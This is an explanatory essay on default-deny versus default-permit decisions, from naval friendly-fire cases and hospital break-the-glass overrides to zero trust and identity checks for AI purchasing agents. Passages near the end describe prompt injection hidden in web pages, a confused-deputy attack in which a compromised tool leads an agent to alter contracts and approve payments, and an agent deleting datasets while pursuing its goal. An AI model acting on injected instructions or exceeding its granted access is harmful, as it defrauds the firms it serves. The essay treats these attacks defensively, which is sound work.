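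According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information he had. Fogarty reached almost the opposite verdict on Rogers. The U.S. Navy also blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, and "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning people did not press their objections hard enough. Fatigue may also have contributed. Crews in the group often had little sleep between long shifts, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*.

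Holding fire whenever IFF is down would also be dangerous. The Houthis did fire missiles at ships, and a crew that waits for a perfect identification may be too late to stop one. This is a reason to give crews several ways of recognising friendly forces, so that when one system fails they don't have to choose between shooting at their own pilots and leaving the ship undefended.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

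On the morning of 2 March 2026, two days after a war with Iran began, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. In the official American account, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. CENTCOM also said that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. Kuwait's defence ministry had first announced only that "several" American aircraft had crashed and that their crews were safe, according to Janes, a defence publisher.

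Press reports have attributed the shootdown to a Kuwaiti fighter jet. CENTCOM's phrase could refer to a fighter, but it more naturally refers to missiles fired from the ground. In June, three Iranian pilots told state television that they had bombed an American base in Kuwait, and that the raid so confused the Kuwaitis that one of their fighters shot down the F-15s. Janes reported this as a claim. The pilots had an obvious reason to take credit, and it is unclear how they could have known who fired.

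The distinction matters for working out what went wrong, because a ground battery may have only a radar track and a missing reply to go on, whereas a fighter pilot can sometimes fly closer and look. Which default applied also depends on the orders Kuwaiti forces had been given, which the first statements did not include. CENTCOM said on 2 March that the cause was under investigation.

Early official accounts can also be badly wrong. Crowe first announced that Flight 655 had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty's investigation found that the plane was flying more slowly, climbing and inside the corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*).

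Even so, the loss of three jets in one incident suggests a shared cause. If each jet had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being mistaken for an enemy, the chance of all three being mistaken would be 1 in a billion. A wrong code, a failed data link or one crew's false belief about who was in the area could affect all three at once. No enemy aircraft flew in Iraq in 2003, but some of the aircraft in the Kuwait incident were hostile, so holding fire on all aircraft by default would have been much more dangerous than in Iraq.

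### Who could have corrected the mistake?

Someone nearby usually knew the truth, but the people about to fire did not hear from them in time.

| Case | Why no useful reply came | Who knew or suspected the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Stark | The ship sent its first warning after the Iraqi pilot had fired | Stark's own crew |
| Flight 655 | Its pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency | Iranian air traffic controllers and some of the crew of USS Sides |
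| Black Hawks | One IFF mode had the wrong code, and the other failed for unknown reasons | The crew of the radar plane, earlier that morning |
| Gettysburg | The ship's IFF was faulty | The jets' own crews |

In the first three cases, the people who fired took silence or location as a sign of hostility, although the other side did not know it was under suspicion. An honest party can clear itself only if it knows it is suspected and has a way to respond. A crew should have some reason to think the other side received its question before it counts silence as evidence.

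Answering a challenge can be risky too. On 8 June 1988, USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot answered, turned as the ship directed, and immediately came close to hitting another civilian aircraft. The American embassy had to apologise. A demand for proof can harm a party that cooperates fully, and any decision about whether to require a check should take this harm into account.

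Asking a third party would often have been quicker. The captain of Sides had already judged Flight 655 harmless by the time Rogers fired, but nobody on Vincennes asked him, even though the two ships shared a radio network. A purchasing agent that doubts a message from a supplier can similarly call the number the firm already has, which works even if whoever sent the message never answers.

### What inquiries cannot measure

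These cases are a poor guide to how often a default works, because governments seldom investigate encounters that end without disaster. The day before the Vincennes incident, the crew of USS Halsey thought an Iranian F-14 might be a threat and warned it away. Nobody fired, and the encounter is on record mainly because investigators were looking into what happened the next morning. Similarly, the public might never have heard about Gettysburg's near miss if the ship had not hit the other jet.

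Suppose one default leads to disaster in 3 of 300 encounters and another in 3 of 30,000. Each would produce three inquiries, with equally alarming accounts of confusion and missed warnings, although the second default's disaster rate is 100 times lower. Comparing them would require knowing how many unidentified aircraft the crews encountered, how many of those were hostile and what happened each time.

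The same gap makes it hard to tell which warning signs matter. Silence features in most of these shootdowns, but it may have been just as common in encounters that ended peacefully. The Vincennes investigation reported that American ships challenged 150 aircraft in the month before the shootdown, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were commercial. But the published breakdown omits how many of each kind answered, and a crew would need those numbers to know what silence meant.

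The side that fired, or failed to fire, also ran most of these inquiries. Fogarty was on the staff of the command responsible for Vincennes, and he did not have the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage. Iran, which took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989, maintained that the airliner was in Iranian airspace when the missiles hit it. An official inquiry can still be the best source available. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* treats the Navy's investigation as more authoritative than a congressional one, because the Navy cross-examined everyone involved while the congressional team interviewed only enlisted sailors.

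## Why does computer security refuse by default, and what does that cost?

Air forces change their default with the situation, but computer security usually refuses by default. The MIT computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic reason in 1975. Their eight design principles for protecting stored information include *fail-safe defaults*, their name for default-deny rules on access. They credited E. Glaser with suggesting the idea in 1965.

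### Which mistakes get noticed

Their argument starts from the fact that whoever writes the rules for a large system will forget something. Suppose the furniture maker keeps its designs in a shared folder. Under default-deny, the manager lists the people who may open the folder and forgets the new apprentice, who complains the same morning. Under default-permit, she lists the people who may not open it and forgets a salesman who has left for a competitor. The salesman will not complain, and nobody else has a reason to test his old account.

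The harm from a mistake depends on how long it lasts. If locking out the apprentice costs $50 a day and the manager fixes it within a day, the mistake costs $50. If the salesman's access causes an average of $2 of harm a day but lasts two years, it costs $1,460.

There is good evidence that excessive permissions go unnoticed. Shen, Shan and Zhou observe in *Multiview* that users tell administrators when a system refuses them but rarely complain about having too much access. The tool in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) checked 193 public configurations for widely used web applications. Anybody could have inspected these configurations before, yet the tool found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of them. The maintainers confirmed 54 of the vulnerabilities and fixed 44.

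But the argument also assumes that people notice wrongful refusals and correct them easily, which is less certain. An apprentice knows whom to ask for access, but a new customer whose order the agent refuses may buy a table elsewhere without the firm ever hearing about it. A wrongly approved payment is also easier to notice than a wrongly shared file, because a missing $20,000 shows up in the accounts while a copied design leaves nothing missing. Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning is therefore strongest for employees opening files and weakest for strangers asking for money. Refusing a stranger's payment request may still be right, but for a separate reason, which is that the loss would be so large.

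Correcting a refusal can also create a new security hole. Shen and colleagues adapt a real case in which Alice, a volunteer, needs to read the 2021 applications, but the server opens that directory only to staff. The administrator can safely fix this by giving her access to that directory alone. Giving her access to every year's applications is easier, and so is adding her to the staff group, which lets her open everything that staff can. Alice stops complaining after any of these changes, so the administrator gets no sign when a change gives her too much access.

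When 20 people, 11 of them professionals, tried to fix five real problems like this, 44% of their fixes were insecure. With Multiview, which lists possible fixes and what access each would allow, the figure fell to 2%, and diagnosis took 62% less time. This was a small test, but Shen and colleagues also cite a study of real-world cases in which 38.1% of fixes introduced a security misconfiguration. On one forum, the most popular answer to an access problem was to turn off the web server's access control completely.

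If that 38% also applies to the furniture maker, a wrongful refusal costs $50 plus a 38% chance that the fix leaves a hole costing $1,460, or about $600 on average. That is still less than the $1,460 mistake, but default-deny's advantage is much smaller than it first appeared.

Clearer explanations of refusals would help prevent insecure fixes. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) traces many such fixes to trial and error, which it attributes partly to messages that don't give enough information about why access was refused. A purchasing agent that refuses new bank details could tell the sender that someone must confirm them using the phone number on file. This would help an honest supplier without giving a fraudster much, as long as the agent does not reveal the number or offer to use a different one.

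### Firewalls and approved software

A typical firewall compares each attempted connection with an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. The list for the furniture maker's web server might be:

1. Allow anyone to connect to the website.
2. Allow computers in the office to connect to the maintenance login.
3. Block everything else.

Suppose an employee installs a customer database on the server and forgets to set a password. Strangers on the internet cannot reach it, because neither of the first two rules covers it. If the last rule were "allow everything else", anyone could open the database as soon as it started running.

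The first rule lets in every stranger, since a shop's website would be useless otherwise. This firewall will therefore also let through an attacker's harmful request, so the website needs its own rules about what a visitor may do once connected.

An approved list works similarly for software. Before a program runs, the computer calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the program's contents, and looks for it on a list of approved programs. Traditional antivirus software instead looks for the fingerprints of known malicious programs. A new virus is on neither list, so the antivirus software lets it run and the approved list blocks it.

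The approved list also blocks legitimate updates, because changing a program changes its fingerprint. Somebody has to approve each update, and until then the firm may be running an old version with a known flaw. The firm could instead approve anything that carries a trusted publisher's digital signature. That saves work, but it allows every program the publisher signs, including faulty ones. An approved program can also do harm if an attacker controls its instructions, which is a particular problem with AI agents.

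### How zero trust handles one request

For years, organisations put most of their defences at the edge of their network, so an attacker who got inside could move around freely. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), guidance from NIST, compares this to an airport where everybody passes one security checkpoint, and then passengers and staff mix in the departure area as if all of them were safe. *Zero trust* puts a checkpoint next to each thing worth protecting, and does not trust a request just because it comes from inside the network.

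The system has three main parts. The *policy engine* decides whether to grant a request. The *policy administrator* carries out that decision by opening or closing a connection. The *enforcement point* sits between the user and the resource, such as a database, and lets through only the connections that the policy administrator has set up.

Suppose Maria, a personnel officer, wants to look up a colleague's record from her company laptop:

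1. A program on the laptop intercepts her request and sends it to the policy administrator.
2. The policy administrator passes it to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine weighs the evidence about Maria, the laptop and the database, and approves the request.
4. The policy administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway in front of the database, for example by giving both a key for this session.
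5. Maria reads the record over an encrypted connection.
6. The connection closes when she finishes. The policy administrator can also end it early if it times out, if Maria fails a repeat identity check or if there is a security alert.

The policy engine can draw on five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could establish about Maria's request |
|---|---|
| The request itself | Which database she wants, and whether her software is on an approved list |
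| Records about users | Whether she works in personnel and has proved who she is |
| Records about devices | Whether the laptop belongs to the company and has the latest security updates |
| Rules for the database | Whether it requires a second proof of identity or bars connections from abroad |
| Threat reports | Whether the laptop has been contacting addresses used by malicious software |

An organisation can require every condition to hold, or it can combine the evidence into a score and set a threshold for each resource. The second method resembles the break-even rule, because a database that could do more harm in the wrong hands can have a higher threshold. It also allows partial access. If Maria's laptop is missing an update, the policy engine might let her read records but not change them.

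Some policy engines also consider a user's recent activity. Rose and colleagues give the example of an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and suddenly asks for more than 100. A system that judged each request separately would approve them all, because each falls within the employee's role, but the sudden increase suggests that somebody has stolen the account.

Approval covers one session with one resource. If Maria then wants the payroll system, the policy engine makes a new decision. Rose and colleagues allow the check to have happened "sometime recently" rather than immediately before each action, so for a short period a thief could use her open session.

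Zero trust causes wrongful refusals too. Rose and colleagues warn that mistakes in the settings may block legitimate requests at first, so organisations should expect a period of "tuning". How long it lasts depends partly on how many wrong refusals and approvals they will tolerate. The whole organisation also depends on the policy engine and policy administrator, so if either stops working, employees may be unable to open anything.

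Maria's request was easy to judge because her employer had a record of her and had issued the laptop. Rose and colleagues state that their principles do not apply to anonymous public or consumer-facing business, because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. For some outsiders, they suggest other arrangements: passwords for registered customers, a shared identity system for employees of a partner organisation, and internet access for visitors to a building, with the organisation's own systems hidden from them.

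The furniture maker has no record of the timber supplier's new accounts agent, so a zero-trust system would refuse it access whether or not it was honest. Someone at the furniture maker would still have to decide whether to register the agent, and zero trust offers little help with that decision.

### What should happen when the lock breaks?

The designers of a security system have to choose in advance what happens when it fails. An electric door lock that needs power to stay locked *fails open* when the power goes out, while one that needs power to unlock *fails closed*. If a fire cuts the power, a door that fails closed could trap people inside. But a vault that failed open would let in any thief who could cut its power.

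A fail-safe default in computing keeps people out, but lock makers call a lock "fail-safe" if it opens when it loses power. The meanings are opposite because lock makers worry about people being trapped, while computer scientists worry about intruders.

A fire exit protects against both dangers because its push bar opens the door from the inside without power, while the outside stays locked. The purchasing agent could likewise have different rules for different actions. If it loses contact with the service that verifies identities, it could keep answering questions and paying registered suppliers at their existing accounts, but hold every change of bank details.

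Attackers can also cause failures deliberately. If the agent accepted new bank details whenever the identity service was down, a fraudster could flood the service with traffic and then send the details. If the agent stopped all its work, the same flood would close the business for the day. If the agent holds only a few dangerous actions, the attacker gains little either way.

### When hospital staff override the rules

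Strict access rules carry an unusual risk in hospitals, because a doctor who cannot open a patient's record may give the wrong treatment. *Most clinicians admit to sharing EMR passwords* reports that a majority of 299 surveyed residents, medical students, interns and nurses had opened an electronic record system with a password that a colleague had improperly given them. They said strict confidentiality rules could make it hard to get the information they needed for their work.

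The survey relied on what people were willing to admit, so it may understate how common password sharing is. Besides giving someone extra access, sharing a password keeps the hospital from knowing who read a record, because the system logs the password's owner. The hospital also doesn't learn that its rule was blocking legitimate work, because a nurse who borrows a password has no need to complain.

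Many hospitals provide an official way around their access rules, called "break the glass" after the glass on a fire alarm. According to *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, its purpose is to let staff bypass the limits of their role in an emergency. The American Medical Association describes the usual steps: the user provides extra proof of identity and writes down a reason, the system opens the record, and compliance staff then monitor each access. In effect, the hospital permits access by default to anyone who gives a reason under their own name.

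Staff may use the override for routine work. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, studied the access logs of a hospital's record system and found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a review of research, cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 people, about 45% of the system's users, used self-authorization to open about half of 100,000 patient records.

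It is unlikely that half of those records involved emergencies. More likely, the ordinary rules did not match how staff worked, although some staff may have been snooping. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues likewise write in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* that users of electronic health records often get round security rules to do their daily work.

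Frequent overrides make review much harder. Reviewing 50,000 overrides at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Suppose 50 of them were snooping and the reviewer had time to check 500 at random. She would find an average of 0.5 cases. If better ordinary rules had reduced the total to 500 overrides, including the same 50, she could have checked them all.

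Similar problems arise with automated cabinets that store medicines on hospital wards. A nurse can override the cabinet to take a medicine before a pharmacist has checked the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of studies of these cabinets, describes frequent overrides that were not urgent. Possible causes included confusion about when overrides were allowed and the inconvenience of queuing. One proposal is to record a medical reason for each override. Like the apprentice's complaint, and unlike a borrowed password, that record could show administrators what to fix.

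Hospitals can also reduce overrides by applying this protection to fewer records. In *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, the AMA objects to requiring the procedure for every record of a hospital employee or an employee's close family. It suggests letting employees request the protection instead, so that doctors lose less time opening the records of those who don't.

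Break-the-glass overrides deter misuse because the hospital knows who its staff are and can discipline them afterwards. An unidentified party has little reason to fear that discipline. If an unknown doctor asks the clinic's agent about an unconscious patient's allergies, the agent should not let the doctor override the rules just by typing a reason. It could ask a clinician on duty to use the override and take responsibility for it. The doctor might then get an answer in minutes, and the clinic would know whom to question later.

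### Applying zero trust to AI agents

In May 2026, security agencies in several countries published advice on applying these ideas to AI agents. The most relevant to a purchasing agent is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Its five co-authors, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, include CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency.

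The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys, and organisations to keep a registry of the agents they trust. Systems should deny access to any agent or key not in the registry. A central decision point should check identity and authority for each request while the agent is running. Organisations should also give their agents an approved list of tools and regularly verify the listed versions.

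Checking each request prevents an agent from relying on an approval that is no longer valid. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent gets broad access when it starts up and keeps using the saved approval. An attacker who takes over its scheduling software can then reach sensitive account functions. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that designers should be sceptical of saving access-check results for speed. For the furniture maker, a saved approval might let a billing company keep changing invoices after the timber supplier has fired it.

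In another scenario, a purchasing agent has broad access to a firm's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Security experts call the agent a *confused deputy*, because it has a power the attacker lacks and is tricked into using it for the attacker. The records look normal, since a trusted agent carried out every step. A fraudster who emails new bank details to the furniture maker's agent is trying a simpler version of the same trick.

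Verifying the agent's identity would not stop either attack, because the agent is genuine. The firm has to limit what the agent can do and check whether each action is authorized. An agent that can draft a change of bank details but cannot apply it is much less useful to a fraudster, however persuasive the email.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, rather than refuse them outright. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which acts need human approval. Otherwise, someone who can talk an agent into a payment could probably also persuade it that the payment was too routine to need approval.

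The more cases an agent refers to people, the more of their attention it takes up. Suppose the furniture maker's agent refers 20 requests a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. The manager will see one fraud every 50 working days on average, after approving about 1,000 honest requests. She may well stop reading them carefully, as Patriot crews stopped questioning a system that was nearly always right. The agencies advise classifying acts by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse, which would let the firm save the manager's attention for changes of bank details and other large risks.

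They suggest requiring several agents to agree on acts with moderate stakes, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. But agents built on the same language model may share errors, as the two Patriot batteries did, so a phone call to the supplier would be a better second check.

France and Germany's cybersecurity agencies reached similar conclusions that month. Their *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (ANSSI, 2026) recommends limiting the access rights of systems built on language models, making their decisions transparent and having people supervise the critical ones.

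The six agencies' most restrictive recommendation is to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A firm that followed it would not let an agent change bank details, even with a perfect identity check. That is a reasonable precaution while, as the agencies acknowledge, methods for testing agents are still immature. But the firm would lose the time an agent could save on such tasks, and the agencies do not estimate that loss.

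The registry is useful for controlling access to the furniture maker's accounts, a narrower use than its wording might suggest. Unregistered agents have no need to use them, so denying them access is sensible. If the firm also refused to read their messages, it would lose new customers who sent agents to ask for a price. The firm needs a way for honest newcomers to make contact and then prove whom they represent.

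## How can an AI agent check whom it is dealing with?

An honest newcomer's agent can support its claims about itself in several ways, most of which use digital signatures. To sign a message, a program combines the message with a long secret number, its *private key*. Anyone with the matching *public key* can then check that the signer had the private key and that nobody has changed the message since.

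A valid signature shows little more than control of a key. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, point out that it can prove which key signed a transaction but not that the key belongs to Jane Smith, finance chief of a particular company. A thief may have copied the key. An honest but incompetent agent may sign an order for 500 planks instead of 50. An attacker may also have hidden instructions in a web page that the agent read, a trick known as *prompt injection*. The resulting order would still carry a valid signature, because the genuine agent signed it and signing protects only the message from tampering, not the agent that writes it.

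### Signed web requests

Websites usually recognise automated visitors by their internet address or by a name that the visitor's software sends. Anyone can send a false name, and agents often rent their internet addresses from a cloud company. Web Bot Auth adds a signature to each request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describe how it works:

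1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs its request and includes that address, a fingerprint of the key, and the times when the signature starts and expires.
3. The website fetches the key from the address, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The website checks the signature and applies whatever rule it has for that address.

Signatures are mainly useful for linking an agent's requests over time. If the timber supplier's ordering agent has signed from the same address for a year, the furniture maker can tell that today's request comes from the same source. The signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether it is honest or whether the supplier authorised the request. A long good record at one address is some evidence that the agent is reliable. But an operator with a bad record can switch to a new address, so a lack of complaints against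 a new address is almost no evidence of reliability.

A faulty check can let a fraudster benefit from somebody else's record. Suppose a website keeps all the keys it has seen in one list. A fraudster sends an ordinary request from his own address, and the website stores his key. He then sends a second request that gives a famous company's address but carries his own signature. The website finds his key in the list, accepts the signature and credits the request to the company. The company has no way to detect this. Meunier and Major therefore require websites to store each key together with the address that published it.

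The signature may also cover less than a shop expects. An agent can follow the draft while signing only the website's name and a few details about the signature itself. Anyone who obtains such a request can reuse its signature on another request to the same site, including a different order, until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Agents can also sign the page address and a fingerprint of the request's contents, and a shop should require both before it accepts an order.

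The draft includes no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can only take the key down and wait, because websites that saved a copy will keep accepting it until they next refresh that copy.

Most web requests carry no signature. Meunier and Major write that a website learns nothing about a sender from a missing signature, which is true as long as few honest agents sign their requests.

### Signed agent cards

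An agent looking for a seller needs information about it before sending anything. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced so that different companies' agents could work together, provides this through an *agent card*. *AI Identity* describes the card as a file at a standard place on a website, listing the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. In version 1.0 of the protocol, publishers may sign their cards, and other agents should check any signature they find.

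According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the agent first rewrites the card in a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, because a harmless difference in layout would otherwise make the signature check fail. It then fetches the key that the signature refers to from a published set and uses it to test the signature against the rewritten card.

Checking the signature shows whether a card was altered after its publisher signed it. But a fraudster could write a card for "the timber supplier's accounts agent", sign it with his own key and give the address where he published that key, and the card would pass every step of the check. The checking agent also needs a list of signers it accepts and a rule for withdrawn keys, as *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out. Even then, the signature isn't evidence that an agent is good at the skills on its card, since a trusted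 signer may exaggerate.

### Tokens that record delegation

OAuth is the standard that lets one app use somebody's account with another without learning the password. A firm can use it to give an agent limited access:

1. The user logs in to the service that holds her data and approves what the agent may do.
2. The service issues a *token*, a piece of data that stands for those permissions and has an expiry time.
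3. The agent sends the token with each request.
4. The service checks that the token is genuine and current, and that it covers the request.

If the token identifies only the user, the service's records will attribute everything the agent did to her. An IETF draft that Attribit ID cites adds a second token for the agent, so the records can name both. Tobin South and colleagues proposed a fuller version in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), with one token for the user, one describing the agent, and one recording what the user allows the agent to do.

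Checking is harder when a request passes through several agents. NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth can support one party acting for another, but does not fully settle what happens when agent A passes a task to agent B, which then calls agent C. WorkOS, which sells login software, tells firms that depend on deep chains to "expect to pioneer". A 2020 OAuth standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, lets a token list the earlier agents in a chain, but services must treat those names as information only and base their decisions on the user and the latest agent. They therefore treat a request that passed through a compromised agent earlier in the chain like any other.

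Many tokens also work for anyone who has them. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people often leave such tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. It recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and describes a way to tie a token to its holder's private key so that a stolen copy is useless by itself. NIST finished its wider guidelines on protecting tokens in September (NIST, 2026).

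OAuth depends on the service trusting whoever issued the token. The furniture maker has no reason to trust a token from a server it has never heard of, so OAuth is much more useful for controlling the firm's own agent than for judging a stranger's.

### Verifiable credentials

A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement by one party about another that a third party can check. It comes closest to solving the furniture maker's problem. Suppose the timber supplier gives its new accounts agent a credential stating that the agent may send invoices on its behalf until 31 December. The furniture maker's agent checks the supplier's signature, the expiry date and any list of cancelled credentials. It also sends a fresh random number for the accounts agent to sign with its own key. Someone who copied the credential but doesn't have the key would fail this check.

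If every check passes, the furniture maker's agent can accept invoices from the newcomer. It should still refuse to change the bank details, because the credential covers only invoices.

Getting the supplier's real public key is the difficult part, because a fraudster who sends a fake credential can also send a fake key. The firm could ask for the key by phone, or rely on a bank or company register to vouch for it. This takes as much effort as phoning to confirm the bank details, but the firm has to do it only once and can then check hundreds of messages without another call.

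Credentials can also reveal less than a paper document would. In IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft for agent cards, the issuer signs a hash of each fact, which is a code computed from it. The holder reveals only the facts that the other party needs, and that party checks them against the signed hashes. An agent could prove that it may spend $1,000 without revealing its user's home address.

### One purchase from start to finish

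A *payment mandate* is a signed record of what a user allows an agent to buy. TechRadar's *Know your agent* names two frameworks for this, AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Google and Mastercard contributed them to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards and now maintains both frameworks. In the version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025, users approve a specific basket of goods if they are present for the purchase, or sign limits in advance if they will be absent.

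Suppose Priya wants an oak table from the furniture maker for at most $900, and will be asleep when her agent buys it. In simplified form, the purchase might go like this:

1. Priya's agent turns her request into a mandate. Her phone displays it, she approves it with her fingerprint, and the phone signs it.
2. Her agent finds the furniture maker's selling agent and checks the signature on its card.
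3. Her agent asks for a table in a signed web request and attaches the mandate.
4. The selling agent replies with a signed offer of one oak table for $850, delivered on Friday.
5. Her agent accepts and sends the mandate and the offer to the payment provider. The provider checks both signatures, confirms that the price is within the limit and that nobody has used the mandate before, and charges her card.

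Each step checks one claim and leaves another to trust:

| Claim | What somebody checks | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Priya wants an oak table for up to $900 | Her phone signed the mandate | She read it properly before approving it |
| The seller is the furniture maker | An accepted key signed the card | The seller's agent is still under the firm's control |
| The buying agent acts for Priya | The mandate names the agent's key | Nobody has manipulated the agent |
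| The table is oak and will arrive on Friday | The seller signed the offer | The offer is true |
| The payment is one that Priya allowed | The price is within the mandate's limit | She would have wanted this table |

If Priya's agent accepts any seller with a valid signature, a fake shop can pass every check by publishing a card and signing an offer, then take $850 for a table that doesn't exist. Her mandate limits the loss to $900, which is a good reason to sign narrow mandates. The signatures also help in ordinary disputes. If the furniture maker promises an oak table and sends a pine one, Priya has the signed offer as evidence.

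Whether she can recover her money depends partly on how she paid. Fisher and McCormack note that card payments trace back to banks that have checked their customers' identities, whereas a payment between cryptocurrency wallets may leave nobody to pursue.

Fisher and McCormack propose combining checks on four things: the human, the company, the agreement and the agent's authority. Each check would be imperfect, but a fraudster would have to defeat all four. Both have an interest in the proposal, since Fisher runs a digital-ledger company and McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes. The idea is still sensible, as long as the checks don't share a weakness, which the two Patriot batteries may have done. For example, a thief who can unlock Priya's phone gets past every check that depends on it.

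### Checking an unknown human

A successful login shows that the party logging in has the account's password, phone or other proof, but no longer that a person is present, because many people give these things to their agents. Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, says that an agent can legitimately pass all three classic tests (something the user knows, has or is). According to NIST, businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from the customer, and work on giving consumers' agents their own login credentials is still at an early stage.

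It often doesn't matter whether a request comes from a person or her AI agent. A shop that sends a $30 order to a customer's usual address has little need to know which of them typed it. It matters more when a person has to give consent, as when a patient agrees to share a medical file. The shop also can't rely on the picture puzzles that websites use to exclude machines. Fisher and McCormack cite a 2024 study in which AI models solved every puzzle they attempted in Google's version.

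#### Calling back

When a message asks the furniture maker to pay a supplier through a new bank account, the firm can call the supplier on a number it already had. This check holds up well against AI imitation because the firm chooses whom to call. A fraudster who sounds exactly like the supplier's bookkeeper will still fail the check unless he can also answer her phone.

A fraudster posing as a supplier could try to change the phone number on file before asking to change the bank details. If the firm accepts a new number by email in March, it may call the fraudster in April to confirm his new bank account. A purchasing agent should therefore guard suppliers' phone numbers as strictly as their bank details.

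Voice and video imitation is much more dangerous when the other side arranges the call. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting with AI-generated imitations of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee had reportedly been suspicious of the first message, but the meeting reassured him. The meeting was worse than no second check because the fraudsters controlled it. A call to the finance chief's usual number would probably have exposed the fraud.

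#### Proof of personhood

A *proof-of-personhood credential* shows that its holder is a real human, ideally without revealing which one. An issuer checks the person, for example by looking at a passport or by scanning their eyes, as the company World does. It then issues a credential and tries to make sure nobody gets two. When a website requires proof, the holder's device produces a mathematical proof that it has a valid credential. In a well-designed system, comparing these proofs doesn't reveal that two websites have the same visitor.

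This would help a shop that gives one free sample to each person, because a fraudster could no longer pose as 1,000 customers. It would hardly help with the bank details, because the fraudster is also human and can get a credential honestly. People can also lend or sell their credentials to someone else's agent, so a website can tell that a human once obtained the credential but not whether one is there now.

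The privacy risks depend mostly on the first step, in which the issuer has to handle passports or body scans. People can't change their irises if the scans leak. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World, then called Worldcoin, to stop collecting such data there. If the issuer and the websites can match their records, they can track a person from site to site. Even a perfectly private system would exclude people who lack documents or refuse a scan, and the harm to them would grow as more websites required proof.

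Meunier and Major recommend that a signing key represent a company, a role or an automated service, because websites could use a key tied to one person to track that person. A shop that wants to know which person is behind an agent therefore wants information that Web Bot Auth was deliberately designed not to provide.

### Should agents be free to pass on their authority?

SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, makes the common argument that firm limits on an agent's permissions also limit what an attacker can do by manipulating it. NIST adds that an agent with broad access may cause damage even without an attacker, because it can delete whole datasets while trying unexpected ways to reach its goal.

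Some systems mark a permission "do not delegate" or let it pass through only a fixed number of parties. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp objects to these common limits, arguing that whoever sets them can't know how other firms organise their work. For example, a limit of three fails when one firm adds a security check as a fourth step.

He also gives an example in which a limit on delegation makes a system less safe. A user has permission to search and change a database, and she wants to run a search using a program she doesn't fully trust. The safest option is to give the program permission only to search. If the rules forbid her from delegating, she might give it her own credential instead. The program could then change the database as well, and its actions would appear in the records as hers.

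Karp cites his consulting experience rather than figures. But most clinicians in the hospital survey admitted using a colleague's password, which suggests that people do behave this way when access rules obstruct their work.

Karp opposes limits on who may hold a permission, while SpruceID argues mainly for limits on what the permission allows, so they disagree less than they seem to. Karp's own solution to the database problem depends on a narrow permission.

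Lowering a permission's spending limit can reduce the average loss more than shortening the chain of agents. Suppose an attacker has an independent 1% chance of taking control of each agent in a chain, and a successful attacker spends everything the permission allows. With three agents and a $20,000 permission, the chance of a loss is about 3% and the average loss is about $594. With ten agents and a $300 permission, the chance rises to nearly 10%, but the average loss is only about $29.

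People still disagree about what to do when someone wants to break a rule against delegating. Karp would ask people not to delegate, let them do so if they give a reason, and use the record of exceptions to improve the rule. This approach, like a hospital's break-the-glass override, suits employees better than strangers' agents. A long chain of delegation also makes it harder to find out who was responsible, and Fisher and McCormack want evidence that somebody authorised every link.

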